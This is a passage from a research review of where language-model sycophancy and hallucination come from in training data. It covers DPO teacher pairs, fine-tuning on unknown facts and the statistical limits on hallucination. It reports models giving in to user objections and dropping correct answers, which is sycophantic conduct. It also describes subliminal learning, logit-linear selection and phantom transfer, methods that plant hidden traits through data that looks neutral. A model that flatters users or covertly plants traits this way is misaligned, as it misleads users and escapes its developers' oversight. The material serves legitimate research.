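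The published rates also fit a different explanation. Larger models in the Qwen3 and Llama families tend to give in more often, so the more sycophantic teacher is usually also the larger one. Replacing the ratio of sycophancy rates with the ratio of parameter counts gives an R² of about 0.82. With so few pairs, that fit isn't meaningfully better, but the correlation can't show whether the difference in size or in sycophancy matters. The pairs in which the larger teacher was less sycophantic give conflicting results. With OLMo 2, the student became more sycophantic when the chosen responses came from the smaller but more sycophantic teacher. With Qwen3 14B and 4B, it became more sycophantic when they came from the larger, slightly less sycophantic teacher. A cleaner experiment would use two copies of one model as teachers and make only one of them sycophantic.

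Qwen3 0.6B is the less sycophantic teacher only for some kinds of objection. When the user names a wrong answer, it gives in slightly more often than Qwen3 32B (59.1% against 54.0%).

Blank and colleagues repeated the experiment with Tülu 3, whose own GPT-judged preference data had lowered the sycophancy rate. They kept the prompts but replaced the responses with ones from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B. DPO then raised the rate from 11.4% to 27.0%, so the choice of responses, not the prompts, determined whether sycophancy rose or fell. However, the same training reduced how often Tülu 3 adopted a wrong answer named by the user, from 71.4% to 59.7%. The experiments covered only two pipelines, one kind of sycophancy, and students with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They don't show whether the choice of teachers also affects flattery or one-sided advice, or whether larger students would respond the same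 way.

### Is DPO itself to blame?

DPO is one of several methods that learn from a contrast between favoured and disfavoured responses. Blank and colleagues used six others (KTO, IPO, ORPO, SimPO and two versions of APO) to train OLMo 3 on the full preference dataset. The student models dropped between 32.4% and 44.5% of their correct answers, compared with 31.6% for DPO. The highest figure is unreliable because about half of that model's second answers contained no readable choice.

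SFT on the chosen responses alone raised the rate from 12.5% to 21.3%, less than half of DPO's increase. Contrasting the teachers therefore had a much larger effect than imitating them. This makes it harder to attribute sycophancy to a single training stage, because the effect of the same chosen responses depends on whether developers use them for SFT or for preference training, and in preference training it also depends on the rejected responses they are paired with.

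### What the pairs contain

Blank and colleagues looked for conversations where a user objects and the chosen response gives in, which would be an obvious cause of sycophancy. They searched the conversations with several turns, which make up only 4% of the dataset, for phrases that users might use to correct a model. A language model then checked the 257 candidates and found that just 11 involved a factual correction. In all 11, both responses did what the user asked, and the chosen one was the better answer.

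The dataset could still have taught a general preference for agreement, as Shapira and colleagues propose for human preference data. To test this, Blank and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 grade how strongly each response endorsed the user's stance, without being shown which one had been chosen. Agreement was rare, appearing in 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. Pairs in which only one response agreed are more informative.

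| User's stance | Pairs in which only one response agreed | Agreeing response was chosen |
|---|---|---|
| True | 1,481 | 87.3% |
| Impossible to verify | 822 | 49.6% |
| False | 3,761 | 10.6% |

The correcting response was the chosen one about nine times out of ten, which is unsurprising because a weak model is more likely to miss that a premise is false. If the student had learned to value agreement from these pairs, it should also have learned to correct false claims, so a preference for agreement can't explain the rise in this dataset. The high share of chosen corrections also fits a result from Yang and colleagues, who found that DPO made OLMo 3 less likely to accept one person's account of a quarrel.

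The audit doesn't refute the same explanation for human ratings. Model size or GPT-4.1 determined most of the labels here, but people chose the responses in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and more agreeable responses won more often in those datasets. The judge also had instructions to ignore praise, politeness and warmth, so the audit can't rule out a difference in tone that affects how the student handles objections.

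### How a trait can pass through unrelated data

Researchers had already transferred traits through unrelated data on purpose. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported the best-known case in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up. Researchers use a system prompt to tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything besides numbers and fine-tune a student model on the rest, without the system prompt. The student becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

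Nief and colleagues argued that the effect was an artefact of LoRA, because it disappeared when they trained all the weights. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) showed that full fine-tuning can also produce the effect but needs more data. With 25,800 number lists, a fully fine-tuned student named the cat only 3% of the time, while a student with the smallest possible LoRA adapter did so 87% of the time. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Repeating a small dataset many times worked poorly compared with adding new examples.

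Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, produced similar effects without having a teacher write anything. Their method, logit-linear selection, starts with an ordinary preference dataset and a system prompt s that describes the desired trait. It gives each pair the score

[log p(chosen | s) − log p(rejected | s)] − [log p(chosen) − log p(rejected)]

Suppose a model's log-probabilities are −40 for the chosen response and −42 for the rejected one, a gap of 2. If adding a system prompt changes them to −39 and −44, the gap grows to 5, and the pair's score is the increase, 3. The researchers keep the highest-scoring pairs and train a student model on them without the system prompt. When the system prompt used for scoring said to answer in Spanish, the student began to answer in Spanish, although the dataset contained no Spanish.

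Aden-Ali and colleagues explain this by treating a trait as a direction and each training example as a small push along or against it. The content of most examples is unrelated to the trait, but nearly all of them still push slightly one way or the other. Many small pushes in the same direction can add up to a visible change. The OLMo 3 case resembles these experiments but differs in several ways.

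| | Subliminal learning | Logit-linear selection | Delta learning in OLMo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the trait | System prompt given to the teacher | System prompt used to select pairs | Existing differences between two teachers |
| Training data | Filtered number lists | Selected preference pairs | Ordinary preference pairs |
| Training method | SFT | DPO | DPO |
| Student related to the teacher? | Usually; transfer is otherwise weak | Not necessarily | No |
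| Transfer intended? | Yes | Yes | No |

The OLMo 3 data is also less neutral than a list of numbers, because nobody removed every trace of deference from it. Similar datasets have contained more clues than their makers thought. Feng and colleagues describe a related experiment, called phantom transfer, in which a teacher model with a hidden preference answered ordinary requests and the researchers filtered out every reference to that preference. Readers and language models could often still identify the preference from the remaining text.

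Another study of the same pipelines suggests that other traits can spread this way too. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, compared the brand that models name first (Nike, for running shoes) with the one they recommend (Brooks). DPO raised OLMo 3 7B's probability of picking the recommended brand over the famous one by 24 percentage points on average. Yet Parikh searched 260,000 preference pairs and found only three requests for a recommendation in which the chosen response named the recommended brand. Parikh suspects that the models used to judge or write the responses passed on their taste, but didn't retrain a model to test this.

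### Searching for the responsible pairs

A small effect in most pairs would be hard to find by reading them, but a scoring method might still pick out the worst pairs. Blank and colleagues first tried Goodfire's activation method, which had worked for harmful requests in OLMo 2, on the objection test. Removing up to 60,000 of the top-scoring pairs, almost a quarter of the dataset, and retraining did not reduce sycophancy.

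They then used logit-linear selection with a system prompt that began "You yield to social pressure". They chose this prompt from 12 because it raised the SFT checkpoint's rate of changing answers from 22.6% to 38.6% on a separate set of questions. A prompt telling the model to be "extremely sycophantic" raised the rate by only 0.8 points. Students trained on the 25,000 highest-scoring Qwen3 pairs were at most three points more sycophantic than students trained on 25,000 random ones. With OLMo 3's own training settings, the two groups did not differ. Removing the top 25,000 pairs from the dataset also had no effect.

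The same selection did increase sycophancy when Blank and colleagues applied it to Tülu 2.5's preference data, which draws on sources such as Stack Exchange and Reddit. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also reports that pairs selected with a sycophancy prompt made students more sycophantic than random pairs did. Because the method can find pairs in some datasets that teach sycophancy, its failure on the Qwen3 pairs is more informative.

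Training on random subsets of the Qwen3 pairs suggests why removing 60,000 pairs achieved so little. With 10,000 pairs, the student dropped 14.3% of its correct answers, barely more than before DPO. With 50,000 it dropped 27.3%, and with 75,000 it dropped 31.1%, about as many as the released DPO checkpoint. Even if all 60,000 removed pairs had been Qwen3 pairs, another 65,000 would have remained, enough to bring the rate to roughly 30%. Blank and colleagues infer that developers could discard over 70% of the dataset without reducing sycophancy, but that holds only if the remaining pairs all come from the two Qwen3 teachers. A random sample of 75,000 pairs from the full dataset would include only about 36,000 of these.

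Blank and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread across the whole dataset, which is the most natural reading. But filtering could still work on a spread-out signal. Suppose that the pairs' effects on sycophancy follow a bell curve with an average of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 1. Only 51% of pairs would increase sycophancy, yet all 75,000 together would have a total effect of 1,500. The top 1% alone would contribute about 2,000, so removing those 750 pairs would more than cancel the total. The searches therefore failed either because the pairs all have similar effects or because neither score measures those effects accurately.

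Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, offer another explanation for similar failures in OLMo 3's SFT data. The model may already have learned many habits as part of an assistant persona, and almost any training that evokes the persona brings them all out. When they fine-tuned the model on coding problems alone, it began to present both sides of political questions. DPO on strong and weak responses might likewise push OLMo 3 towards a more capable assistant persona that also gives in to objections. That would fit the close relationship with teacher size, and it would mean no particular group of pairs had taught the model to give in.

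## Which hallucinations come from what the pretraining text says or leaves out?

Hallucinations seem easier to trace than sycophancy, because a false statement is about something specific that researchers can search for. Deleting errors from the pretraining text would help only where the text contained the falsehood. It would not help where the text contained the truth, or where it had so little on the subject that the model could only guess.

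### Searching for the false statement

For HALoGEN, Ravichander and colleagues collected about 150,000 answers from 14 models. They split each answer into claims and checked each one against a reference, such as the public index of Python packages. For some tasks, they also searched pretraining corpora for possible sources of the errors they found.

| Task | What the researchers searched for | Result |
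|---|---|---|
| Writing Python code | Package names missing from the public index | The corpus contained 38% to 72% of them, depending on the model |
| Finding a senator who attended a given college | A Wikipedia article with the senator's real college | Commonly present for Llama models |
| Describing a meeting between people who never met | A document that mentions both people | Rarely present |
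| Simplifying a text | Terms that the model had added | The corpus contained 65% of them |

The code results look like the clearest case of copied errors, but the evidence is limited. Some of the package names belonged to discontinued packages, to functions inside other packages or to programs in other languages. Others were placeholders such as "my_class" and "your_module", which any large collection of code probably contains, so finding them doesn't show that the model copied them. The samples are also small. The 72% for Llama 3 70B is 21 of 29 names, found in a substitute corpus. For OLMo, whose real corpus was available, the share was 28 of 73 (38%).

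The invented meetings are better evidence because a single document mentioning both people was enough to count as a possible source. One prompt asked about a supposedly famous meeting between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, who died 25 years before Nietzsche was born. Documents mentioning both people were still rare for all three models examined, so the models had apparently made up most of these meetings.

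The criteria differed between tasks, so the shares can't be combined into an overall breakdown of causes. An error can also have two causes. For example, the corpus may contain both accurate reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and conspiracy sites that claim he was born in Kenya. Ravichander and colleagues did not retrain any model, so they could show what the text contained but not whether it caused the errors.

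Some hallucinations have little to do with gaps in the model's knowledge. Among 100 false claims in news summaries by the better models, 83 misreported the article in the prompt and 17 added outside information. In a separate sample of 50 false claims by OLMo 7B, 46% added outside information. For each of OLMo's additions that they could look up, the researchers checked ten relevant training documents and found no source in them.

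### When the model has stored the truth

A correct article in the corpus doesn't guarantee that the model learned from it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, 2026) tested separately whether models had stored a fact and whether they could recall it. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, including that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test storage, they gave the model the Wikipedia text leading up to the fact and asked it to complete the fact. To test recall, they left out that text and asked four questions, two about where Oasis played its first gig and two about which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

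GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third. The gap between storage and recall was largest for obscure subjects. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of the pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. It could recall 84.6% of the stored facts from the popular pages but only 63.3% of those from the obscure ones. When reasoning models worked through a question before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that they couldn't recall directly. The models already had the information in these cases, though adding more documents about these facts might still make them easier to recall.

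The definitions make the difference look larger than it might otherwise be, because a model had stored a fact if it passed either of two tests but knew the fact only if it passed all four questions. The result also depends heavily on model size. Gemma 3 1B failed to store 85% of the facts, while the 27B version failed to store 23%. Most tracing studies use models closer to these sizes, so the hallucinations they trace will more often come from facts that the model never stored. Even for the largest models, Wikipedia is a favourable test because developers are likely to give it priority in pretraining. The results don't show how well the models store rarer facts, such as a birthday that appears in one local obituary.

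### How often must a fact appear?

Models recall facts better when those facts appear more often in the pretraining text. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that this relationship is strong across languages and visible early in pretraining. How often the two halves of a fact appear together seems to matter most. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) scored how closely a model's internal representation of a relation, such as the one between a company and its chief executive, fit a simple linear form. The score correlated at 0.82 with how often the two names occurred together, but only at 0.66 with how often the first one occurred at all.

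Facts that appear often also tend to come from more sources and in more wordings, so these correlations can't isolate the effect of repetition. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, controlled repetition directly by mixing biographies of 20,000 invented people into web text, with each person appearing between 1 and 256 times. A model of about 40 million parameters rarely learned facts it had seen eight times or fewer. Recall rose from 20% to 80% as exposures increased from about 10 to about 100.

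These thresholds don't carry over to large models. In the study of linear representations, for instance, OLMo 7B needed far less exposure than OLMo 1B to reach a high score. The training method matters too: when Lu and Zhang trained the same small model on the same text with less precise 4-bit arithmetic, it needed about 1.5 times as many exposures to reach the same recall, although its loss on ordinary web text was only about 2% higher. Two models can therefore be trained on identical text, predict it almost equally well and still differ in which rare facts they get wrong.

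Repeating a fact in the pretraining text isn't always enough for a model to learn and retain it. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports near-perfect recall of invented facts after 1,000 exposures each, if the model was large enough to hold them all. But *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes experiments in which models could answer questions about a fact only if they had seen it in several wordings, and others in which models forgot a fact unless the text repeated it periodically. *LMEnt* (2025), which counts mentions of an entity even when the name varies, also concludes that frequency alone doesn't determine which facts a model learns and forgets.

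In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) took a checkpoint from partway through pretraining, edited the documents that came next and repeated that part of the training. For example, they could break up every joint mention of "Paris" and "France" and then test whether the model still learned that Paris is the capital of France. Their results supported a link between joint mentions and learning, but the documents their search methods found did not fully explain which facts the model knew. A count of matching documents is therefore only a rough guide to what the model has had a chance to learn.

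### Why error-free text still produces errors

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a well-trained base model will generate falsehoods even if its training text contains none. It does this by comparing generation with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones drawn from the training distribution and half are random plausible errors. A language model can take this test if we count a statement as accepted whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues show that

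generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, usually tiny compared with |E|. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their share of the training distribution.

Suppose the model wrongly accepts 10% of the errors and wrongly rejects valid statements that make up 10% of the text. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model generates one of them more than 10% of the time. If the model is calibrated, the statements it rejects make up 10% of its output, as they do of the text. Each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones account for at most |V|/|E| of the output, and almost all of that 10% is false. The model therefore generates errors about 20% of the time. The factor of 2 arises because the two error rates add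 up in generation, while the classification test averages them to 10%.

### The birthday example

Classification is bound to fail on facts that follow no pattern. A person's name doesn't reveal their birthday, so a model that has never seen the date can't tell it from the 364 wrong ones. For such facts, the classification error depends on how many the text leaves out, which Kalai and colleagues estimate from the singleton rate, the share of training statements whose subject appears only once. Kalai and Vempala introduced the idea in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), for a simpler setting without prompts or "I don't know" answers.

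In a hypothetical set of 100 statements about birthdays, 80 are about eight famous people, ten each, and the other 20 are about 20 people who appear once. The singleton rate is 20% because it is a share of statements, even though 20 of the 28 people appear only once.

The facts a model has seen help predict its errors because they indicate how many facts it has not seen. If we removed one of the 100 statements at random, there would be a 20% chance that nothing else in the text gave that person's birthday. The next statement from the same source therefore has about a 20% chance of concerning someone new. Alan Turing devised this estimate for events that have not yet appeared in a sample. If the model gives a date for each new person, it will be right once in 365 attempts, so its overall error rate will be about 0.2 × 364/365, or 19.9%.

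The formal bound is a little weaker. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training statements and |E| is the number of wrong answers per question, which is 364 for birthdays. With 100 million statements, a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the lower bound is 20% − 0.5% − 1.5%, or 18%. With one million statements it is about 7.7%, so the usual summary of "at least 20%" assumes a very large amount of text. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can have an error rate close to the singleton rate, so the lower bound for this kind of fact can't be much higher.

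Removing false statements from the training text doesn't remove the floor, because it doesn't fill the gaps. The example had a floor even though its text contained no false birthdays. Real corpora do contain false statements, which models can repeat, and this adds to the errors caused by gaps.

### Can a model escape the floor?

A model could avoid all errors by answering "I don't know" about everyone missing from the text. This doesn't contradict the bound, because the model would no longer be calibrated. Where 20% of the text's statements give a date, the model would put all that probability on "I don't know" instead. In the formula, δ would be 20%, which cancels the singleton rate.

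Pretraining works against this kind of abstention. Kalai and colleagues show that whenever δ is not zero, rescaling the model's probabilities would lower its loss, so pretraining tends to push δ towards zero. Later training has no such constraint. OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, and that it persists because grading gives no credit for admitting uncertainty.

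The bound's simplifying assumptions can also make it overestimate or underestimate a real model's error rate. Many real facts follow patterns, since a name can suggest a nationality and a nationality a language, and a model that learns these patterns will guess better than the birthday example implies. But the bound allows for an ideal learner that remembers everything after one mention, and the small model in Lu and Zhang's experiment fell far short of that. Users also ask about a different mix of people than the text mentions. The error rate could be well below the singleton rate if they mostly ask about celebrities, or much higher if they ask about their neighbours.

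In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested how hallucination varies with the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. They first used lists of film facts to train very simple models that predict each item from the one before it. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The hallucination rate could stay below the share of facts seen once because miscalibration also rose.

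Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned small transformers on 10,000 invented biographies and deliberately made some of the models miscalibrated. In T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucination by about 40% without making answers to direct questions less accurate. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8% to 10%. The measure covered statements the models produced without being asked a question, so a model could improve its score by reciting familiar biographies more often, which would not help a user who asks about someone obscure. These experiments used fine-tuning and had no "I don't know" option, so they support the statistical argument but don't show how much of a commercial model's hallucination it explains.

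### The most influential passages often don't state the fact

If a model guesses when its pretraining text lacks a fact, other text must shape the guess. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched for that text with TrackStar, a gradient method related to influence functions. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 365 million web passages and scored every passage for its effect on thousands of factual answers. To make this feasible, they compressed each passage's gradient to about 65,000 numbers, though together the compressed gradients still took up 87 terabytes.

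The researchers compared TrackStar with BM25, the word-matching formula. BM25 ranked at least one passage that supported the correct answer in its top ten for 84.5% of facts, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. Then the researchers trained the finished model for one step on each top-ranked passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. TrackStar's passages raised it by 2.11 percentage points on average, and BM25's by 0.83. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, those already labelled as stating the fact raised the probability by 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for the sentences TrackStar chose.

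This test favours gradient methods because they select text that would change the finished model's answer, and one more training step measures almost exactly that effect. A passage that taught the model a fact early in pretraining may have little effect when the model sees it again. The results are better evidence of which text can change the answer now than of where the model originally learned the fact. The passages TrackStar selected became more likely to state the fact as models grew and trained for longer, so the mismatch between influential passages and passages that state the fact may be smaller in today's models.

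Many influential passages mentioned only part of the fact. For example, the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye had died in Addis Ababa, but the top-ranked passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California who had campaigned on Ethiopian issues. The model probably guessed the city from the first name. Sindlinger and colleagues found the same pattern in their small models.

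Chang and colleagues also traced 1,592 wrong answers. For 28.5% of them, TrackStar's top ten included a passage that supported the answer. Many of these answers were correct alternatives to the dataset's answer, not falsehoods the model had learned. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor, while the dataset listed him as a comedian. Partial matches were much more common than supporting passages. When the model wrongly identified the language of "Présent" as English, one influential passage repeated a website notice that an entry was "only available in" English and other languages.

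These examples suggest that deleting training passages is an unpromising way to stop a model from guessing. The passage about the professor contained nothing false, and the association between names and places that helped the model with one Alemayehu could lead to a wrong answer about another. Removing every such passage would also remove much of what allows the model to guess correctly.

### Neurons that predict hallucination

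In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked six chat models each trivia question ten times and kept the questions that a model always got right or always got wrong. They trained a simple classifier to tell wrong answers from right ones by the activity of individual neurons. Using fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons, the classifier correctly labelled 70% to 84% of new trivia answers, compared with 56% to 68% when it used the same number of random neurons. It was less dependable on questions about invented things, scoring 43% for Llama 3.1 8B, which is worse than guessing.

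To find out when these neurons arose, the researchers applied the same classifiers to the base models. The classifiers still worked better than chance, and for the Mistral models they scored a hallucinated trivia answer higher than a correct one more than 86% of the time. Fine-tuning also changed the weights of these neurons less than those of most others. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons emerge during pretraining and that later training largely preserves them.

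This is reasonable evidence about when the neurons developed, but not about whether the training data caused them. The researchers did not change any training text, so they can't tell whether the neurons developed because of false statements, missing facts or the task of predicting the next token. The neurons might become active when the model is uncertain, and their activity would then predict errors whatever caused the uncertainty.

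The neurons do appear to be connected with sycophancy. When Gao and colleagues increased their activity, the models generally became more likely to abandon a correct answer after a user expressed doubt, and more likely to accept false premises and harmful instructions. The researchers interpret this as a general tendency to comply with users, including by inventing answers. In the checkpoint comparisons, however, base models mostly kept their answers when a user only expressed doubt, and gave in more often after SFT. Later training may therefore have made the models rely more on neurons that had already formed in pretraining, even if it barely changed the neurons themselves.

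## Why does fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts cause hallucinations?

A model may guess where pretraining left gaps in its knowledge, but fine-tuning can also make it wrong about things it previously got right. Researchers had suspected that training a model to state facts it doesn't know would teach it to make things up. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this by varying the share of SFT examples containing facts the model had not learned in pretraining, while keeping the size of the training set fixed. They linked these examples to the model's errors on facts it had known.

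### Sorting questions by what the model knows

Gekhman and colleagues took simple questions about people, places and works from a public dataset. They gave each question to PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, in ten prompts with different worked examples. For each prompt, they recorded the model's top answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, then sorted the questions into four categories.

| Category | Answers before fine-tuning | Share of questions | Example |
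|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Top answer always correct | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| Maybe known | Top answer sometimes correct | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| Weakly known | Only sampled answers ever correct | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | Never correct | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

They then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions with different shares of unknown facts, for up to 50 epochs (passes through the data). The test questions were about other people and places, so the model could answer them only from what it had learned in pretraining.

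Accuracy fell as the share of unknown facts rose. A set with more unknown facts also has fewer known ones, so the researchers deleted the unknown facts and trained on the rest. After five to ten epochs, when accuracy peaked, the deletion made almost no difference. After 50 epochs, the models that had trained on unknown facts were much worse. They had learned these facts slowly, and the damage came only as they learned them. A regression across all the training runs gave

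test accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

where K and U are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far, as shares of the training set. Learning unknown facts equal to a tenth of the set costs 0.83 percentage points, and learning the same number of known ones gains 0.73. Both effects were less than half as large for kinds of question that were absent from training, but they did not disappear. Learning where obscure places are located made the model slightly worse at naming who founded a company.

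These results suggest stopping training early and removing unknown facts. Keeping only the facts the model knows best is not ideal, however, because training on highly known facts gave 40.5% accuracy at the best stopping point, compared with 43.6% for maybe-known ones. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". When half the facts in the training set were unknown, this cut wrong answers from 57% of test questions to about 22%, but correct answers also fell, from 43% to about 36%.

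### Three explanations for the lost facts

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 1.5B with 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on held-out highly known facts peaked at 93% within two epochs, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When the model was trained without the unknown facts, accuracy stayed stable and ended at 96%. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern, losing 11 to 12 points compared with training on known facts alone. Accuracy fell more on facts the model knew less securely. In the small model, it dropped from 64% to 43% on maybe-known facts.

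There are at least three possible reasons. The first is imitation. SFT trains the model to answer every question, so it may learn to answer whether or not it has the knowledge. The second is limited capacity, where new facts displace old ones as the model fills up. The third is interference, where learning a new fact alters the model's internal representations of similar old facts.

To separate these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model which country each of a set of made-up places was in. Some places had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Two intermediate versions replaced one or two pieces of a realistic name with pieces of an identifier. The model learned all the new facts in both main conditions, but the amount it forgot about real places differed greatly between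 them.

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities before training | Accuracy lost, 10,000 facts | Accuracy lost, 1 million facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points | 39 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points | Not tested |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points | Not tested |
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points | About 4 points |

Interference predicts that a million identifiers and a million names would displace different numbers of old facts, and the results from the intermediate versions fit this explanation too. If limited capacity were the cause, both sets should have displaced about the same number. Simple imitation doesn't explain the difference either, because both sets train the model to answer questions about places it has never encountered.

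The test is weaker evidence against a subtler form of imitation. The model can easily recognise an identifier beginning with "Loc_", so it could learn one way of answering for identifiers and keep another for real cities. Places with realistic names lack this cue. Training on invented facts may also have different effects from training on real ones. Gekhman and colleagues avoided invented facts partly because a model has usually encountered the subject of a new fact before, even if it doesn't know the fact.

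### How one fact can overwrite another

Kaplan and colleagues explain interference by treating the model's knowledge as a memory that links a key, the internal representation of a place, to an answer. When the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the score of "Greece" for Milan changes by

learning rate × push towards "Greece" × overlap between the keys for Bergadena and Milan

If the keys overlap heavily, teaching the model about Bergadena also pushes Milan towards Greece. The model forgets Milan's country when a wrong answer overtakes "Italy". Over many new facts, the risk depends on the accumulated overlap

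S = number of new facts × average squared overlap

and on how far "Italy" was ahead to begin with.

The theory ranks the four kinds of name correctly for 10,000 facts, but it fails when we compare datasets of different sizes using the published similarities as the overlaps. For a million identifiers, S is at least 1,000,000 × 0.45², or about 200,000. For 10,000 name-like places, S can't exceed 10,000. The identifiers should therefore have caused more forgetting, but they caused less (about 4 points against 10.3). Something common to all the representations may inflate the similarity scores, in which case the true overlap for identifiers would be much smaller. Kaplan and colleagues present the theory as qualitative, and the experiment is better evidence for interference than the theory is.

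### Keeping old facts while learning new ones

If interference is the cause, developers may not have to choose between new facts and old ones. Kaplan and colleagues tested a method called self-distillation. They trained the model on known facts for one epoch, saved a copy, and then continued on the full mix with an extra penalty:

total loss = ordinary training loss + λ × difference from the saved copy's output probabilities

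Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. The model can still learn a new answer, but the penalty grows as its other predictions change. The experiments also included a simpler method that trains only the attention layers (which move information between tokens) and freezes the feed-forward layers (which process each token separately).

| Training method | New facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
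|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Standard SFT, known facts only | None in the data | 95.8% |

Self-distillation reduced the loss from about 15 points to 2 while the model learned nearly as many new facts. Penalizing changes to the weights worked much less well, as did LoRA, which retained 83.4% at best. The self-distillation penalty seems to matter most for plausible rival answers. In the experiment with 10,000 name-like places, the loss was about 3 points when the penalty covered only the 76 most likely tokens at each position, compared with about 10 when it covered 76 random tokens.

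Training only the attention layers protects old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones. The model still learned the question format, answering 94.6% of the known training questions correctly. The paper's appendix states that training the whole attention block is not enough to prevent forgetting, but the table's results contradict this.

Ordinary instruction data contains facts only incidentally, so Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned the small model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset. They then tested it on 229 facts it knew before fine-tuning. With standard SFT, accuracy rose from 82.1% to 86.9% after three epochs, then fell to 79.5% after five. Accuracy ended at 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% with attention-only training. A judge model preferred the fine-tuned model's answers to reference answers 50.5% of the time after standard SFT, 52.3%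 after self-distillation and 47.2% after attention-only training.

The remedies seem to work on realistic data, but the problem was small in this test. Standard SFT ended only six questions below its starting point, and stopping after three epochs would have avoided the loss. The test didn't include a version of Alpaca without the unfamiliar facts, so it can't show that those facts caused the decline.

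### When a whole type of fact is new

The overall share of new facts may matter less than how they are distributed. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and major. They taught Qwen2.5 1.5B the facts about 2,000 of them through further pretraining, then used 1,000 of those people for fine-tuning and the other 1,000 for testing. The remaining 1,000 were unknown to the model.

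When all the birth years in the fine-tuning data belonged to unknown people, accuracy on the birth years of known people fell from 54.9% to 25.2%. Accuracy on the other three attributes dropped by one to three points. The researchers then replaced 5% of one attribute's examples with unknown facts. This did little damage when they kept the known examples of that attribute in the data, but severe damage when they removed them. A few unfamiliar facts on their own can thus do more harm than many mixed with known facts of the same type. Removing the known examples also gave the model less practice with that type of question, which may explain some of the difference.

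Training on reasoning questions about unknown people reduced accuracy more on questions with similar wording than on questions with similar meaning. The model lost 16.6% of its accuracy on questions with similar wording but a different meaning, such as whether a birth year is even instead of odd, and only 6.7% on questions with the same meaning in different words. This resembles the interference between similar names, except that here the questions are similar.

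Dang and colleagues also found that models trained on unknown facts paid less attention to the person's name. A model that pays less attention to the name tends to give an answer that would suit anyone. According to *PRISM* (2026), Ghosal and colleagues earlier reported that fine-tuning on poorly stored facts can suppress cues about the subject and produce generic answers. However, when Dang and colleagues added a penalty for changes in the attention layers' outputs, accuracy on a set of real-world questions improved even though attention to the names fell further.

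Their remedy was to save some known facts for the end of training. They first trained the model on unknown facts alone, then on known facts, which made up 20% of the data. Accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts, and was higher than when they shuffled the same examples together. Late examples about universities even helped the model recall birth years. Since those examples could hardly have retaught it anyone's birth year, this suggests that much of the lost knowledge was still in the model but had become harder to retrieve.

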